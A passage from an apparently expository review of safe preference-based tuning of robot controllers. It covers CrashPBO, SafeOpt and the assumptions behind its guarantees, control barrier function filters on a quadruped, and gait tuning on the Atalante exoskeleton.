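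The trade-off was that C-GLISp's answers were less accurate. The best feasible value was −0.584 (lower is better), and among attempts that ended at a feasible point, the median was −0.358 for C-GLISp and −0.522 for GLISp. GLISp came within 5% of the best value in 28 attempts, and C-GLISp never did. *C-GLISp* explains that the method spends more of its evaluations looking for other feasible regions, whereas GLISp uses its remaining evaluations to refine the answer once it has found one. In an easier problem, where about a third of the search space was feasible, both methods ended at a feasible point every time, so the extra labels didn't change that count.

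All these figures describe the final answer and not the failures along the way, which are what damage a real machine. An attempt could have tried sixty infeasible points and still be among the 96. The plot of a single attempt is encouraging, since most points after the first 25, which were random, lay in the feasible region. But there is no count of violations across the 100 attempts.

In the driving study, Zhu again judged 50 simulated runs, with the same five settings as before. She called a run infeasible if the car hit the other car or weaved across the road, or if the computation took longer than the control step. For a run to be satisfactory, the car had to stay within five metres sideways while overtaking and hold steady in its lane otherwise. The winning controller takes a step every 0.085 seconds and plans 23 steps ahead. Its slowest computation took 0.0789 seconds, which leaves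 a margin of 7%, compared with 5% for the controller that GLISp found. The margin is still thin because, as before, any run inside the time limit passed.

*C-GLISp* reports that the car drove smoothly and safely, but not how many of the 50 runs Zhu labelled infeasible. She also didn't repeat the session without the labels, so the study can't show whether they prevented any failures. A computer could have checked the computation time and rejected slow controllers without asking anyone, so labels are most useful for failures that a person recognises but nobody has defined.

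### Comparisons that nobody made

CrashPBO, which Menn and colleagues introduced in 2026, uses a single label that lets the rater report a crash after each run. A crash is any unwanted behaviour that the machine can recover from, even if someone has to reset it. The method then adds virtual comparisons to the data, in which every crashed run loses to every successful one. It doesn't rank crashed runs against each other.

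Suppose a rater has seen two successful runs, A and B, and prefers A. The next run, C, crashes. Plain comparison records only that A beat C, which leaves open whether C was better than B. CrashPBO also records that B beat C. Run D crashes too, so CrashPBO records that both A and B beat it. Then run E succeeds, and the rater prefers it to A. CrashPBO records that choice and also that E beat C and D.

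After five runs, the surrogate is fitted to eight comparisons, although the rater has only stated two preferences and reported two crashes. Plain comparison would have produced four. The additional defeats lower the surrogate's estimates around C and D, so the acquisition rule becomes less likely to choose settings there. CrashPBO needs no second surrogate or penalty weights, and it works with any acquisition rule for comparisons. Its only new requirement is that at least one of the first two runs succeeds.

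Menn and colleagues tested this on four standard functions and on random smooth curves with one to eight variables. They set the crash threshold so that about half of each search space crashed, and allowed ten runs per variable. The average number of crashes per run depended on what each new run was compared with:

| New run compared with | Without crash reports | With crash reports |
|---|---|---|
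| Best run so far | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Previous run | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Another new run | 0.18 | 0.12 |

The top row shows the study's headline result, a 63% reduction in crashes. Part of that reduction comes from a weak baseline. Comparing two new runs already lowers the crash rate to 0.18 without crash reports, and the drop from there to 0.11 is about 39%. Crash reports also slightly improved the final settings in these tests, whereas C-GLISp lost quality in its hardest test.

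The test problems suited CrashPBO, however, because a crash was a low value of the same function that determined the preferences, so the crashing settings were the worst ones. On many machines, the best settings can lie right beside ones that crash. A pendulum, for example, may swing up faster as the gains increase, until it slams into its stop. A smooth surrogate has trouble representing a peak next to a sharp drop, and virtual comparisons near the drop will tend to lower its estimate of the peak. C-GLISp's hardest problem was closer to this case, which may be one reason its answers were further from the best.

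### Three machines

Menn and colleagues then tried CrashPBO on three real robots, comparing each new run with the best so far. The first was a Crazyflie, a palm-sized quadcopter that had to do a backflip. Two settings controlled how long it climbed before the flip and how long it took to recover afterwards. Three lab members each judged 15 trials, starting from the same settings. One ended up with a small flip, another with a round one and the third with a fast one. Nobody had to write a formula for "round", and tuning to a single score could not have produced all three flips.

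Each rater saw two or three crashes, mostly near the edges of the allowed settings. Trials took a median of 75 seconds with a crash and 25 seconds without. The experiment shows that people can use the method to get the flip they like, but not how many crashes the crash reports prevented, because no rater repeated the session without them.

The second robot was a Furuta pendulum, a rod that hangs from the end of a motor-driven horizontal arm. The controller swings the arm back and forth until the rod is nearly upright, then switches to a different control law to balance it. Menn and colleagues tuned two gains for the swing and the angle at which the controller switches. They also included a version with a 5-gram weight on the pendulum. Each method had 20 runs, and this time there were two baselines:

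| Failed swing-ups out of 20 | CrashPBO | Comparisons without crash reports | Random settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added weight | 4 | 8 | 9 |
| 5 g added | 6 | 8 | 12 |

The results favour CrashPBO, but each number comes from a single session. If CrashPBO and plain comparison failed equally often, and if runs were independent, a gap at least as large as the one between 4 and 8 failures would occur about 30% of the time. The simulated tests are better evidence that the reports reduce crashes, because they were repeated many times. Random search needed only five minutes for its 20 runs, while the sessions with a rater took about fifteen. On a machine that survives crashes this well, a few extra crashes may matter less than the rater's time.

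In this experiment, both methods with a rater began with the same settings, but one of those settings failed to swing the pendulum up under CrashPBO and succeeded under plain comparison. The results differed because of the pendulum's starting state and random disturbances. CrashPBO treats every reported crash as having lost to every successful run, so one unlucky run can count heavily against good settings. The rater could repeat uncertain trials, but this helps only if she suspects bad luck.

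The third robot, the Mini Wheelbot, balances on a wheel like a unicycle while a person steers it with a joystick. Four settings determined how strongly it responded to the joystick and how its internal controller behaved. The rater drove it around cones in a figure of eight and, in a separate session, over a ramp. Each session had 20 experiments but only 15 decisions, because the rater sometimes repeated the best settings to remember how they felt. She reported four crashes in the figure of eight because the motion was unstable, and three on the ramp because the robot turned too slowly. These sessions also had no baseline.

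### One label for danger and dislike

Raters reported some behaviours as crashes that are not crashes in the ordinary sense, such as a robot turning too slowly. In the session without the weight, the pendulum's rater reported eight crashes, of which four were failed swing-ups and four were overly aggressive movements. Across the pendulum and the balancing robot, raters reported 21 crashes, 7 of which were movements they rejected as too aggressive or too slow.

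Menn and colleagues chose this so that the rater wouldn't have to define a constraint. The choice is reasonable, because an aggressive swing that hits the cable protection is unpleasant to watch and also wears the machine out, so a rater would struggle to say whether it was dangerous or merely bad. The distinction hardly matters if the only aim is to stop the search from returning to such settings.

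Using a single label for crashes and disliked behaviour matters more when someone wants to reuse the data. A second rater may like slow turns but would still want to avoid falls, and nobody can tell from the label which judgements she should keep and which runs she should judge again. The algorithm also can't treat danger more strictly than dislike, because falls and slow turns lose to the same successful runs and neither is ever ranked below the other. Crash counts are harder to interpret too, since they can drop because the robot has become safer or because the rater has become more tolerant.

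A rater who uses the label freely also discards information. If she reports eight of the first ten runs as crashes, the algorithm gets no data on which of the eight came closest to working, which would be useful when most of the search space is bad. C-GLISp avoids some of these problems by using two labels and still asking for a preference between two infeasible runs. In *Safety-Aware Preference-Based Learning for Safety-Critical Control* (2021), the user compares runs on performance and separately rates each run's safety on an ordered scale. The extra questions make more work for the rater, but that seems worthwhile whenever failures could hurt someone.

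### Trying only settings that look safe

Both C-GLISp and CrashPBO need failures to learn from. SafeOpt, which dates from 2015, starts from settings that are already known to be safe and expands outwards. It needs a numerical score, with higher values being better, and a threshold below which a run counts as unsafe. Each round works as follows:

1. A Gaussian process predicts the score μ and the uncertainty σ for every candidate on a grid of settings.
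2. The algorithm keeps the candidates whose pessimistic prediction, μ − βσ, is above the threshold. These form the safe set.
3. Within the safe set, it looks for settings that might be the best, and for settings near the edge whose results might make the safe set larger.
4. It runs whichever of these has the most uncertain prediction.

Suppose the threshold is 0 and β is 2. A candidate with a predicted score of 0.5 and an uncertainty of 0.1 has a pessimistic score of 0.3, so the algorithm may try it. If the uncertainty were 0.3, the pessimistic score would be −0.1, and the algorithm could not try the candidate until nearby runs had reduced the uncertainty.

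Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause were the first to use SafeOpt on a real robot, in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015). Their quadcopter, a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, had to move one metre sideways and stop, and the score combined position error, speed, tilt and control effort over five seconds. They tuned two gains, starting with a pair that made the quadcopter fly poorly but stably. In 30 runs, SafeOpt found a fast, smooth controller and never tried an unsafe one. According to Berkenkamp and colleagues, an ordinary Bayesian optimiser would have started with the most uncertain pair of gains, which made the quadcopter unstable.

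This result is hardly comparable with the two or three crashes in 15 backflips, although it looks better, because the tasks are so different. A sideways step has an obvious score, and a low score is a reasonably good warning of instability, but there is no such score for how beautiful someone finds a backflip. The raters also wanted three different flips.

### What the guarantee depends on

If its assumptions hold, SafeOpt keeps every run above the threshold with a probability the engineer chooses, such as 95% for the whole search. It also finds the best settings it can reach without leaving the safe region, so it misses any better settings beyond an unsafe gap.

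The guarantee depends on β, which has to be large enough for the real score to stay within the predicted bounds at every setting and in every round. One common formula is

β = B + R √( 2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)) )

where R describes the size of the measurement noise, δ is the tolerated probability of failure, and γ measures how much the runs so far could have revealed about the function. B is an upper bound on the function's norm, a number that is larger for functions with bigger and sharper changes. (Its full name is the reproducing kernel Hilbert space norm, and it depends on the smoothness that the Gaussian process assumes.)

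Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) report in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants they knew of replaced this formula with a rule of thumb, usually a constant such as 2, 3 or 4. Berkenkamp and colleagues used 2 for the quadcopter. The safety theorem no longer applies when such a constant is used.

To see whether this matters, Fiedler and colleagues generated functions with a norm of 10. The formula would set β above 10 for these functions, but the researchers used 2. Across 100 functions, with 10,000 random data sets each, the real function left the predicted bounds for 27% of data sets on average. This share varied greatly between functions, so a few successful trials on one machine are weak evidence about the next. They then ran the full SafeOpt algorithm 10,000 times on one such function, and 2,862 of the runs tried at least one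 unsafe setting.

Using the correct β restores the guarantee but makes the search more cautious. If β were 10, the candidate from the example above, with a score of 0.5 and an uncertainty of 0.1, would have a pessimistic score of −0.5, so the search could not try it. Older versions of the formula can stop exploration completely. Fiedler and colleagues found that SafeOpt performed well and stayed safe with a tighter version, but they knew the norms because they had generated the functions themselves. When they gave the algorithm a norm that was too small, it violated the threshold again.

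An engineer with a real machine doesn't know the norm, and in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe conclude that no one can currently derive a reliable bound on it from ordinary engineering knowledge. This is a more serious problem than the choice of β because better software can't fix it. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) shows that noise is also a problem, since standard methods tried unsafe settings in its simulations when the measurements contained occasional very large errors.

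Stenger and colleagues note that SafeOpt can still be usefully cautious with a constant β, and the quadcopter is a good example. But an engineer who uses a constant β should describe the method as careful, and should not claim 95% safety based on a theorem whose conditions nobody has checked.

### The price of caution

Menn and colleagues also ran SafeOpt in their simulated tests, with β set to 2. On random curves, where they gave every method the correct smoothness assumptions, SafeOpt rarely crashed but ended with settings no better than those from random search. On the standard functions, where the assumptions were only approximate, it sometimes got stuck near its starting point, and it crashed slightly more often than CrashPBO. The result fits the way the algorithm works, because SafeOpt must stay close to known settings and so learns slowly about others. An independent comparison would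 still be welcome, since Menn and Trimpe also co-wrote the critique of SafeOpt.

The grid also limits how many gains can practically be tuned. Berkenkamp and colleagues used 100 values for each of two gains, which gave 10,000 combinations. Four gains at the same resolution would give 100 million. Some variants avoid the grid, including one by Fiedler and colleagues, but each needs its own assumptions.

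The starting controller also has to score above the threshold, as Berkenkamp and colleagues point out for their quadcopter. If it scores exactly at the threshold, any uncertainty about neighbouring settings means they might fall below it, so the safe set can't grow. Someone must therefore decide in advance how much worse than the starting controller a run may be, because the algorithm can't determine how much risk is acceptable.

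### Why a label cannot replace a measurement

Fiedler and colleagues propose a simpler safety rule that does not use the norm. The engineer must know the largest possible measurement error and a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the score can change with the settings. Suppose a run scored 1.0 above the threshold, the error is at most 0.2, and the score changes by at most 4 for each unit of gain. The real score was then at least 0.8 above the threshold, so every setting within 0.8/4 = 0.2 units of the tested one is safe.

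This calculation needs a score, so it can't be done with only a label. A run labelled "no crash" may have had a large margin or barely survived, and without the margin we can't calculate how far the settings can change and still be safe. More raters or better surrogates would not fix this. Nor would comparisons, since the preferred run of two can still be unsafe. Comparisons and crash reports can make failures rarer, but a guarantee that covers untried settings needs some further information about how close the successful runs came to failing.

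Methods that combine preferences with safety guarantees therefore still need some numerical information. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018) describes a version of its algorithm in which comparisons determine what counts as good, while sensors measure the safety quantities. Someone tuning a backflip could do the same, with people judging the flip and a motion-capture system checking the height above the floor. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026) relies on a baseline option whose score is known, and keeps a running budget that limits how far the total safety of all choices can fall short of the required level. Earlier good choices can then offset a later bad one, which is reasonable when losses add up but not when a single bad choice could make a reactor explode.

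Researchers disagree about whether engineers can supply the other assumptions. Fiedler and colleagues consider a Lipschitz constant a realistic assumption, because control engineers already work with such limits and can estimate them from physics or a good simulation. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) replies that estimating it is about as difficult as estimating the norm. Estimating it from runs of the real machine is also circular, because those runs would have to be safe before anyone knew the limit. Still, the Lipschitz constant has a plain meaning, so an engineer can argue about whether 4 is a plausible value, which few could do for a norm of 10.

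*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues, 2026) avoids both quantities. Its method draws many random functions that fit the measurements so far and uses their highest and lowest values at each setting as bounds. On a real Furuta pendulum, the method started from safe settings and improved the controller in 20 rounds without violating a constraint. It still needs measured constraints, and its guarantee holds only if the real function resembles the random ones. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) drops the assumptions about the safety function but allows a chosen share of runs to be unsafe.

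The right method depends on how much damage a failure would do. Fiedler and colleagues themselves recommend crash-aware methods where a few failed runs do no lasting damage, because bolder exploration can then find better settings. A backflipping Crazyflie is one example. CrashPBO defines a crash as a failure the machine can recover from, so it isn't meant for patients or chemical plants. In those cases engineers need measured limits and a safe starting point, or a separate safeguard such as a control barrier function, which overrides dangerous commands whatever settings the tuner has chosen.

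## A four-legged robot tuned behind a safety filter

A safeguard that overrides dangerous commands also needs tuning, because too much caution stops a robot in front of a gap it could easily walk through, and too little means a small camera error can cause a collision. In *Safety-Aware Preference-Based Learning for Safety-Critical Control*, Ryan Cosner and colleagues built such a safeguard for a four-legged robot and let a person tune its caution by comparing runs. A written rule defines which positions are safe, and the comparisons determine how much room the robot leaves for error.

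### How a control barrier function works

The safety filter is a layer between the main controller and the robot, and it relies on a control barrier function. The engineer writes a function h of the system's state x that is positive where the system is safe, zero on the boundary and negative where it is unsafe. The safe set contains every state with h(x) ≥ 0. A controller counts as safe if a system that starts in this set never leaves it.

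Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the mathematics to a theorem by Nagumo from the 1940s: the system stays inside if h never decreases at the boundary. Some later methods required h never to decrease anywhere, which is much too strict, since a robot could then never move any closer to a wall. The modern condition is

dh/dt ≥ −α h

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive number. (The general theory allows other increasing functions of h in place of α h.) Far from the boundary, h may fall quickly. At the boundary the right-hand side is zero, so h may not fall at all. If noise pushes the system outside, h is negative and the condition forces it to rise again.

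At every control step, the main controller proposes a command and the filter looks for the command u that minimises

(u − proposed command)²

while meeting the condition on dh/dt. A safe proposal passes through unchanged, and an unsafe one changes as little as possible. For most robots dh/dt depends linearly on the command, so this is a quadratic program, like the one in GLISp, and a computer can solve it at every step.

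### A robot walking towards a wall

Suppose a robot must stay at least half a metre from a wall, and its main controller always commands a speed of 0.3 metres per second towards the wall. Let h be the distance to the wall in metres, minus 0.5. Walking towards the wall at speed v reduces h at the rate v, so the condition becomes v ≤ α h.

| Remaining gap h | Speed with α = 0.5 | Speed with α = 5 |
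|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 0.30 m/s | 0.30 m/s |
| 0.4 m | 0.20 m/s | 0.30 m/s |
| 0.1 m | 0.05 m/s | 0.30 m/s |
| 0.04 m | 0.02 m/s | 0.20 m/s |

The cautious robot starts to slow down 60 cm before the boundary and the bold one 6 cm before it. Neither crosses the boundary, because the permitted speed shrinks with the remaining distance. The cautious robot takes 4.6 seconds to go from 60 cm away to 6 cm away, and the bold one takes 1.8 seconds.

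On a real machine, α affects safety, although in theory it is purely a matter of taste. Suppose the filter could update its command only every half second. At 5 cm from the boundary, an α of 5 allows a speed of 0.25 m/s, so the robot would be 7.5 cm past the boundary by the next update. With an α of 0.5, it would move just over a centimetre and remain safe. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns that guarantees proved for continuous time do not automatically hold when commands are sampled or delayed. Cosner and colleagues updated their filter's command 20 times a second, which is fast enough for an α of 5 in this example.

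### Settings for what the robot does not know

The quadruped estimates the positions of obstacles from cameras, and its legs don't follow speed commands exactly. Cosner and colleagues added three more settings to allow for this. In the wall example, the condition becomes

v ≤ (α h − φ − a) / (1 + b)

The setting φ allows for legs that move faster or slower than commanded, while a and b allow for errors in perception. If the cameras place the wall 10 cm too far away, h looks 0.1 too large and the speed limit is too high by 0.1α, so a has to be at least 0.1α to compensate. A sideways error also makes the robot's estimate of the obstacle's direction wrong. The harm from that grows with speed, and the term with b compensates for it.

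A proof in the paper shows how large a and b must be. It multiplies the largest possible perception error by the fastest rates at which the relevant quantities can change. With values estimated this way, the simulated robot was safe but didn't reach its goal. Smaller values let it move, but the theory doesn't determine how far to reduce them. That depends on how often the cameras are badly wrong and how much a collision matters compared with a robot that doesn't move, so Cosner and colleagues asked a person.

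### Two questions after each run

The learning algorithm proposes three combinations of settings at a time. The rater compares the runs on performance and also labels each one safe or unsafe. This label is ordinal, meaning it puts a run into one of several ordered categories. The algorithm chooses new settings using LineCoSpar, which searches along one random line at a time.

Both kinds of answer inform the same latent objective f. The algorithm treats runs with f below zero as unsafe, but allows for mistakes:

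P(labelled unsafe) = 1 / (1 + exp(f/c))

where c is the noise in the labels. A run whose f is exactly c above the threshold still has a 27% chance of an "unsafe" label. The labels supply what comparisons alone cannot, a fixed point on the scale that separates acceptable runs from unacceptable ones.

Using one scale for both answers also means assuming that every unsafe run is worse than every safe one. A rater who compares only performance may well prefer a fast run in which the robot brushed a box to a safe but hesitant one. No single f can fit both her preference and her labels, so the algorithm has to treat the conflict as noise.

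Before proposing new settings, the algorithm discards those that don't satisfy

μ + λσ > 0

where μ and σ are again the surrogate's prediction and its uncertainty. This is SafeOpt's test with λ in place of −β and a threshold of zero, but a much milder version of it. Cosner and colleagues set λ to −0.5, so the rule keeps settings that the surrogate gives at least a 69% chance of being acceptable. The β of 2 that Berkenkamp and colleagues used for their quadcopter corresponds to about 98%.

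Cosner and colleagues call their approach "safety-aware" to distinguish it from methods that treat every unsafe run as a catastrophe. In tests on artificial functions, averaged over 50 repetitions, the rule reduced the number of unsafe settings tried and hardly affected how close the search came to the best settings. The rule can't protect the first three runs, because their settings are chosen at random.

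### The exoskeleton study behind the rule

Li, Tucker and colleagues (2020) developed the rule in *ROIAL* for Atalante, a powered exoskeleton that moves the wearer's legs. They wanted to map what each wearer thought of a whole range of gaits, which would normally mean walking in many bad ones. They divided the gaits into a "region of avoidance" and a "region of interest", and their algorithm searched the region of interest for the most informative gait.

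Wearers labelled each gait as very bad, bad, neutral or good. "Very bad" meant that they felt unsafe, or so uncomfortable that they never wanted to repeat the gait. Only these gaits belonged to the region of avoidance. A label with four categories can carry up to twice as much information as a comparison, but Li and colleagues expected labels to be noisier, because wearers had to remember every earlier gait to label consistently and only the previous one to make a comparison. They avoided more categories because these would tire the wearers and make the labels less reliable.

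Three people without disabilities each tried 40 gaits out of 1,750 combinations of step length, step duration and two pelvis angles. The last ten gaits tested the algorithm's predictions. Most of the predicted labels were within one category of the wearer's own, which isn't a demanding test because there were only four categories.

The exoskeleton study used a λ of +0.45, which keeps any gait with at least about a 33% chance of being acceptable. It is odd that the experiment with people inside the machine used the more permissive rule. Li and colleagues considered an occasional bad gait tolerable, and they wanted a map of the wearer's preferences more than a single best gait. But their simulations predicted preferences about as well with a λ of −0.45 as with no restriction, so the more permissive value may have helped little.

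### 120 runs on the quadruped

Cosner and colleagues used a Unitree A1, a commercial quadruped, which had to walk between obstacles to reach a goal. The search covered 13,310 combinations of the four settings. It began with 90 simulated runs, in which the obstacles appeared 10 cm from their true positions. The robot then made 21 runs in a laboratory and 9 outdoors on grass, and each series ended when the user was satisfied.

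The table shows the preferred settings after each stage. The last column, derived from the wall formula, gives the value of h at which a robot heading straight for an obstacle would stop.

| | α | φ | a | b | Stops at h = |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated from the proof | 2 | 0.5 | 0.485 | 0.065 | 0.49 m |
| After simulation | 3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.015 | 0.37 m |
| After the laboratory | 4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.25 m |
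| After the outdoor runs | 5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.10 m |

(For the first row, the paper gives a as 0.0651 and b as 0.485. These are probably the wrong way round, because with an α of 2 and a 10 cm error the proof requires an a of at least 0.2.)

With the preferred settings, the robot passed between the obstacles indoors and outdoors. The team also tried the final settings on other obstacle layouts, which they show on video without giving a success rate. They describe the safety violations in simulation as minor but don't count the unsafe runs at any stage. As in the C-GLISp study, readers therefore can't tell how many failures the labels prevented on the real robot.

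At each stage, the preferred settings let the robot get closer to obstacles. This may have been the right choice, since the real cameras may have been more accurate than the simulated ones, and settings based on the worst case leave a wide margin. But a margin slows the robot in every run and helps only in the rare run where something goes badly wrong. If the bolder settings caused a collision in one run out of a hundred, a rater watching nine runs would have a 91% chance of seeing none. She would then prefer the bolder settings.

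### What remains of the guarantee

The proof's minimum for b depends on the perception error and the shape of h, but not on the other settings. Cosner and colleagues estimated it at 0.065, or 0.485 if the printed order is right. The largest b in the search was 0.05, so by their estimate none of the 13,310 combinations met the conditions of the proof. They acknowledge in their conclusion that they relaxed the safety requirements. Tucker, Li and colleagues (2022) nevertheless overstate the result in *POLAR*, a description of their software for this kind of tuning, when they present the quadruped as an example of tuning "while still preserving safety guarantees". The filter still made the robot safer than no filter would have, but how much safer has to be measured, and 30 runs on the real robot aren't enough to establish that.

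Larger margins would restore the proof, but only where its assumptions hold. The function h represents obstacles as stationary circles and includes only those the cameras have found, so it would omit a glass door that they missed. *Perception-Limited Smooth Safety Filtering* (2025) points out that classical barrier filters implicitly assume full perception of the environment. The proof also assumes that the legs follow speed commands to within a known error, which may not be true on wet grass. Finally, it assumes that the filter can issue any command it needs, but the real robot was limited to 0.3 m/s forwards and 0.2 m/s backwards. When the filter found no solution, the software cut the command to these limits and the team counted the run as unsafe.

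An engineer wrote down each of these assumptions, so each can leave its own specification gap. Even the size of a margin can reflect a social judgement. *Safe-SAGE* (2026) describes a filter with different margins for people and for objects, because a robot that avoids every collision may still pass someone uncomfortably close. The engineers chose those margins, and the filter would enforce bad ones just as strictly.

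### Letting people tune only what is theirs to choose

The quadruped's four settings are of different kinds. How abruptly the robot slows down is largely a matter of preference, but the size of the camera error is a fact that a rater's preferences can't change. In the laboratory, Cosner and colleagues had a motion-capture system that recorded the true positions of the robot and the obstacles. They could have used it to measure the error, set a and b accordingly, and asked the rater only about α. This wouldn't fully separate preference from measurement, because a larger α also needs a larger a, but the software could adjust a automatically.

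Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025), in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, come close to this separation. Their filter has one setting, s, between 0 and 1, and requires that

h at the next step ≥ (1 − s) × h now

With s at 0.1, the system keeps at least 90% of its margin at each step and slows down early. With s at 1, it may go straight to the boundary but not over it. The constraint holds for every value of s in between if the system is linear and the engineer knows the model and the limits. Under those conditions, an engineer could let a rater choose s freely. Wabersich and colleagues ran the filter on an electric motor, which is much easier to model than a robot walking on grass.

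Many complaints about safety filters may concern how the filters intervene. In *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025), 83 people drove in a racing simulator. Some of the filters tested took over completely at the last moment, while others made small, smooth corrections. Drivers felt more comfortable and more in control with the smooth filters, which were at least as robust. In *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues, 2026), people steering a robot arm in virtual reality with computer assistance also reported more trust and less interference when the system included a barrier filter.

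Some users, however, want less protection. *Learning Personalized Safety Interventions for Haptic Human-Robot Shared Control* (Zhang and Tron, 2026) describes a filter that pushes back on a drone pilot's hand when the drone nears an obstacle. Pilots can replay a flight and mark where the push should have been stronger or weaker, and the software adjusts the filter's settings to match. In a demonstration with a real drone, the pilot asked for a stronger push near one obstacle, a weaker one near another and none near a third, and the learned settings removed the push near the third. This is reasonable for a warning system, since the pilot's own command always flies the drone. If the filter could override the pilot, the same request would probably mean braking very late for that obstacle.

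To prevent preferences from weakening a safety rule, Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025), in *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, fix the rules in advance and learn only their relative weights. Each rule gives a run a positive number if the run satisfies it and a negative number if not. When a run has to satisfy two rules, its score is the smaller of the two weighted numbers:

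score = min(w₁r₁, w₂r₂)

Suppose r₁ measures clearance from a wall and r₂ measures punctuality. A careful run gets 0.6 and 1, and a quick run gets 0.2 and 3. With both weights at 1, the careful run scores 0.6 and the quick run 0.2. If w₁ rises to 10, the careful run scores 1 and the quick run 2. But a run that breaks the clearance rule, with an r₁ of −0.1, has a negative score for any positive weights, so it always scores lower than a run that keeps both rules. Ordinary preference weights don't guarantee this. In *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (2026), for example, the learned weights don't enforce the passenger's limit on motion sickness.

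Most methods assume that people prefer safe behaviour. Karagulle and colleagues chose this design because they consider that assumption dangerous when users can't reliably judge safety. The nine outdoor runs on the quadruped show how little information a rater may have. The drawback is that someone must write every safety rule beforehand, and preferences can't correct a rule that is wrong or missing.

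### Who decides what counts as unsafe

Oh and colleagues describe the conditions under which a robot must operate safely, including the states that count as failures, as a kind of social contract between its operator, the public and policymakers. This is a good reason not to let whoever rates the runs set the boundary. But some boundaries, such as how a surgical robot may touch soft tissue, are hard to write down, and researchers have begun to learn these from people too. With *AnySafe* (2025), a user shows the robot images of states to avoid, and the filter adapts while the robot is running.

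Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, ask a person to watch runs and stop any that look unsafe. The algorithm then marks out a region around the states where she stopped them, and sets the region's size using conformal prediction, a statistical method based on ranking. Suppose she has stopped 19 runs. If the next run she would stop is ranked with them by how unusual its final state is, it is equally likely to take any of the 20 places. A region that extends to the most unusual of the first 19 final states will therefore contain the new one at least 95% of the time. The method needs no model of the robot, but future runs must resemble those she watched. Feldman and colleagues used such a region to make a quadcopter fly more cautiously, and tested it in 30 flights across six navigation tasks.

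The 95% refers to states that this labeller would have called unsafe. Feldman and colleagues note that the region depends on how cautious the labeller is, so someone who stops a run only when a crash is certain will get a much smaller region than someone who stops it at the first wobble, even though both regions have the same guarantee.

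## Choosing a walking gait inside a powered exoskeleton

Li and colleagues used ROIAL to map the gait preferences of people wearing Atalante, an exoskeleton that the French company Wandercraft designed for people with complete paralysis of the legs. Motors drive twelve joints at the hips, knees and ankles, and the machine can walk without crutches. Wearers feel each gait they rate, whereas the people who tuned the reactor, the quadcopter and the quadruped judged each machine from outside.

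Atalante's gaits come from a library. For each combination of step length, step duration and similar features, an optimisation program works out in advance how the joints should move to keep the walk stable. The program is too slow to run while someone waits in the machine, so engineers store the results and look them up. The settings to tune are the features that identify a gait in the library. All the stored gaits should be stable, at least in the model, but the program can't calculate which one feels best.

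Engineers have tuned other exoskeletons by measuring how much energy the wearer uses. *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization* (Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues, 2019) reports that this measurement revealed nothing about preferences on Atalante, because the machine does the walking. *Enabling Robust and User-Customized Bipedal Locomotion on Lower-Body Assistive Devices* (Tucker, 2023) describes a similar result in eight people without disabilities. With full assistance, they used about as much energy when they tried to follow the gait as when they let the machine carry them. The mechanical energy needed per metre is easy to compute, but nobody has established how it relates to comfort. Engineers tuning Atalante had no accepted score to start from, whereas the reactor's engineers could write one that worked.

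### Thompson sampling and the first trials

The 2019 algorithm is called CoSpar, short for Coactive Self-Sparring. It uses the pairwise Gaussian process of Chu and Ghahramani as its surrogate and picks each new gait by Thompson sampling. The surrogate describes many curves that could explain the wearer's answers. The algorithm draws one at random and runs the gait where that curve is highest. After the wearer answers, it refits the surrogate and draws again.

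Suppose only two gaits are available. The surrogate predicts a utility of 1.0 for gait A, with an uncertainty of 0.2, and 0.6 for gait B, with an uncertainty of 0.6. If the two predictions are independent, a random draw puts B above A, and the wearer gets B, in about 26% of trials. If further trials lowered B's uncertainty to 0.2 without changing its predicted utility, that share would fall to 8%. Each gait's chance of selection equals the surrogate's probability that it is the best. Exploration therefore fades as answers accumulate, and the engineer doesn't have to choose an exploration weight.

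Tucker says the rule aims to keep cumulative regret low. This is the difference in utility between the best gait and the one the wearer walked in, added up over all trials. Counting every bad run makes sense on Atalante because somebody has to walk through each one, whereas in the reactor simulation a bad run did not matter as long as the final settings were good.

After each trial, the wearer says whether she liked the gait more or less than the previous one. Tucker and colleagues chose this format because wearers had trouble remembering more than two trials at once. It also produces almost one comparison per trial. In simulations with 150 trials, the algorithm learned most slowly when it tested gaits in separate pairs, which produces only about half as many comparisons.

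Three people without disabilities each tried 20 gaits, chosen from 15 step lengths between 8 and 18 cm. They then walked in the gaits that the surrogate predicted to be best, average and worst, in random order, and ranked them without knowing which was which. All three people's rankings matched the predictions, which would happen by chance only one time in 216. One of them repeated the experiment with two settings at a time, first step length and duration, then step length and width, and the blind rankings again matched the surrogate's predictions. However, telling the predicted best gait from the predicted worst is a fairly easy test, and the searches were small, with at most 150 combinations.

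### From two settings to six

CoSpar can't handle many more settings because it keeps a prediction for every possible combination and a table of how each prediction relates to every other. With ten values per setting, three settings give 1,000 combinations and a table of a million numbers. Six settings give a million combinations and a table of a trillion numbers, which would take up about eight terabytes. The algorithm also has to invert this table after every answer. *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (Tucker, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) reports that the wait between trials was already inconvenient with four settings, and that five or more were infeasible.

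Their solution, LineCoSpar, considers only a thin slice of the library at a time. Each trial works like this:

1. The algorithm takes the gait with the highest predicted utility so far and draws a line through it in a random direction in the space of settings.
2. It marks evenly spaced gaits along the line and adds every gait that the wearer has already tried or suggested.
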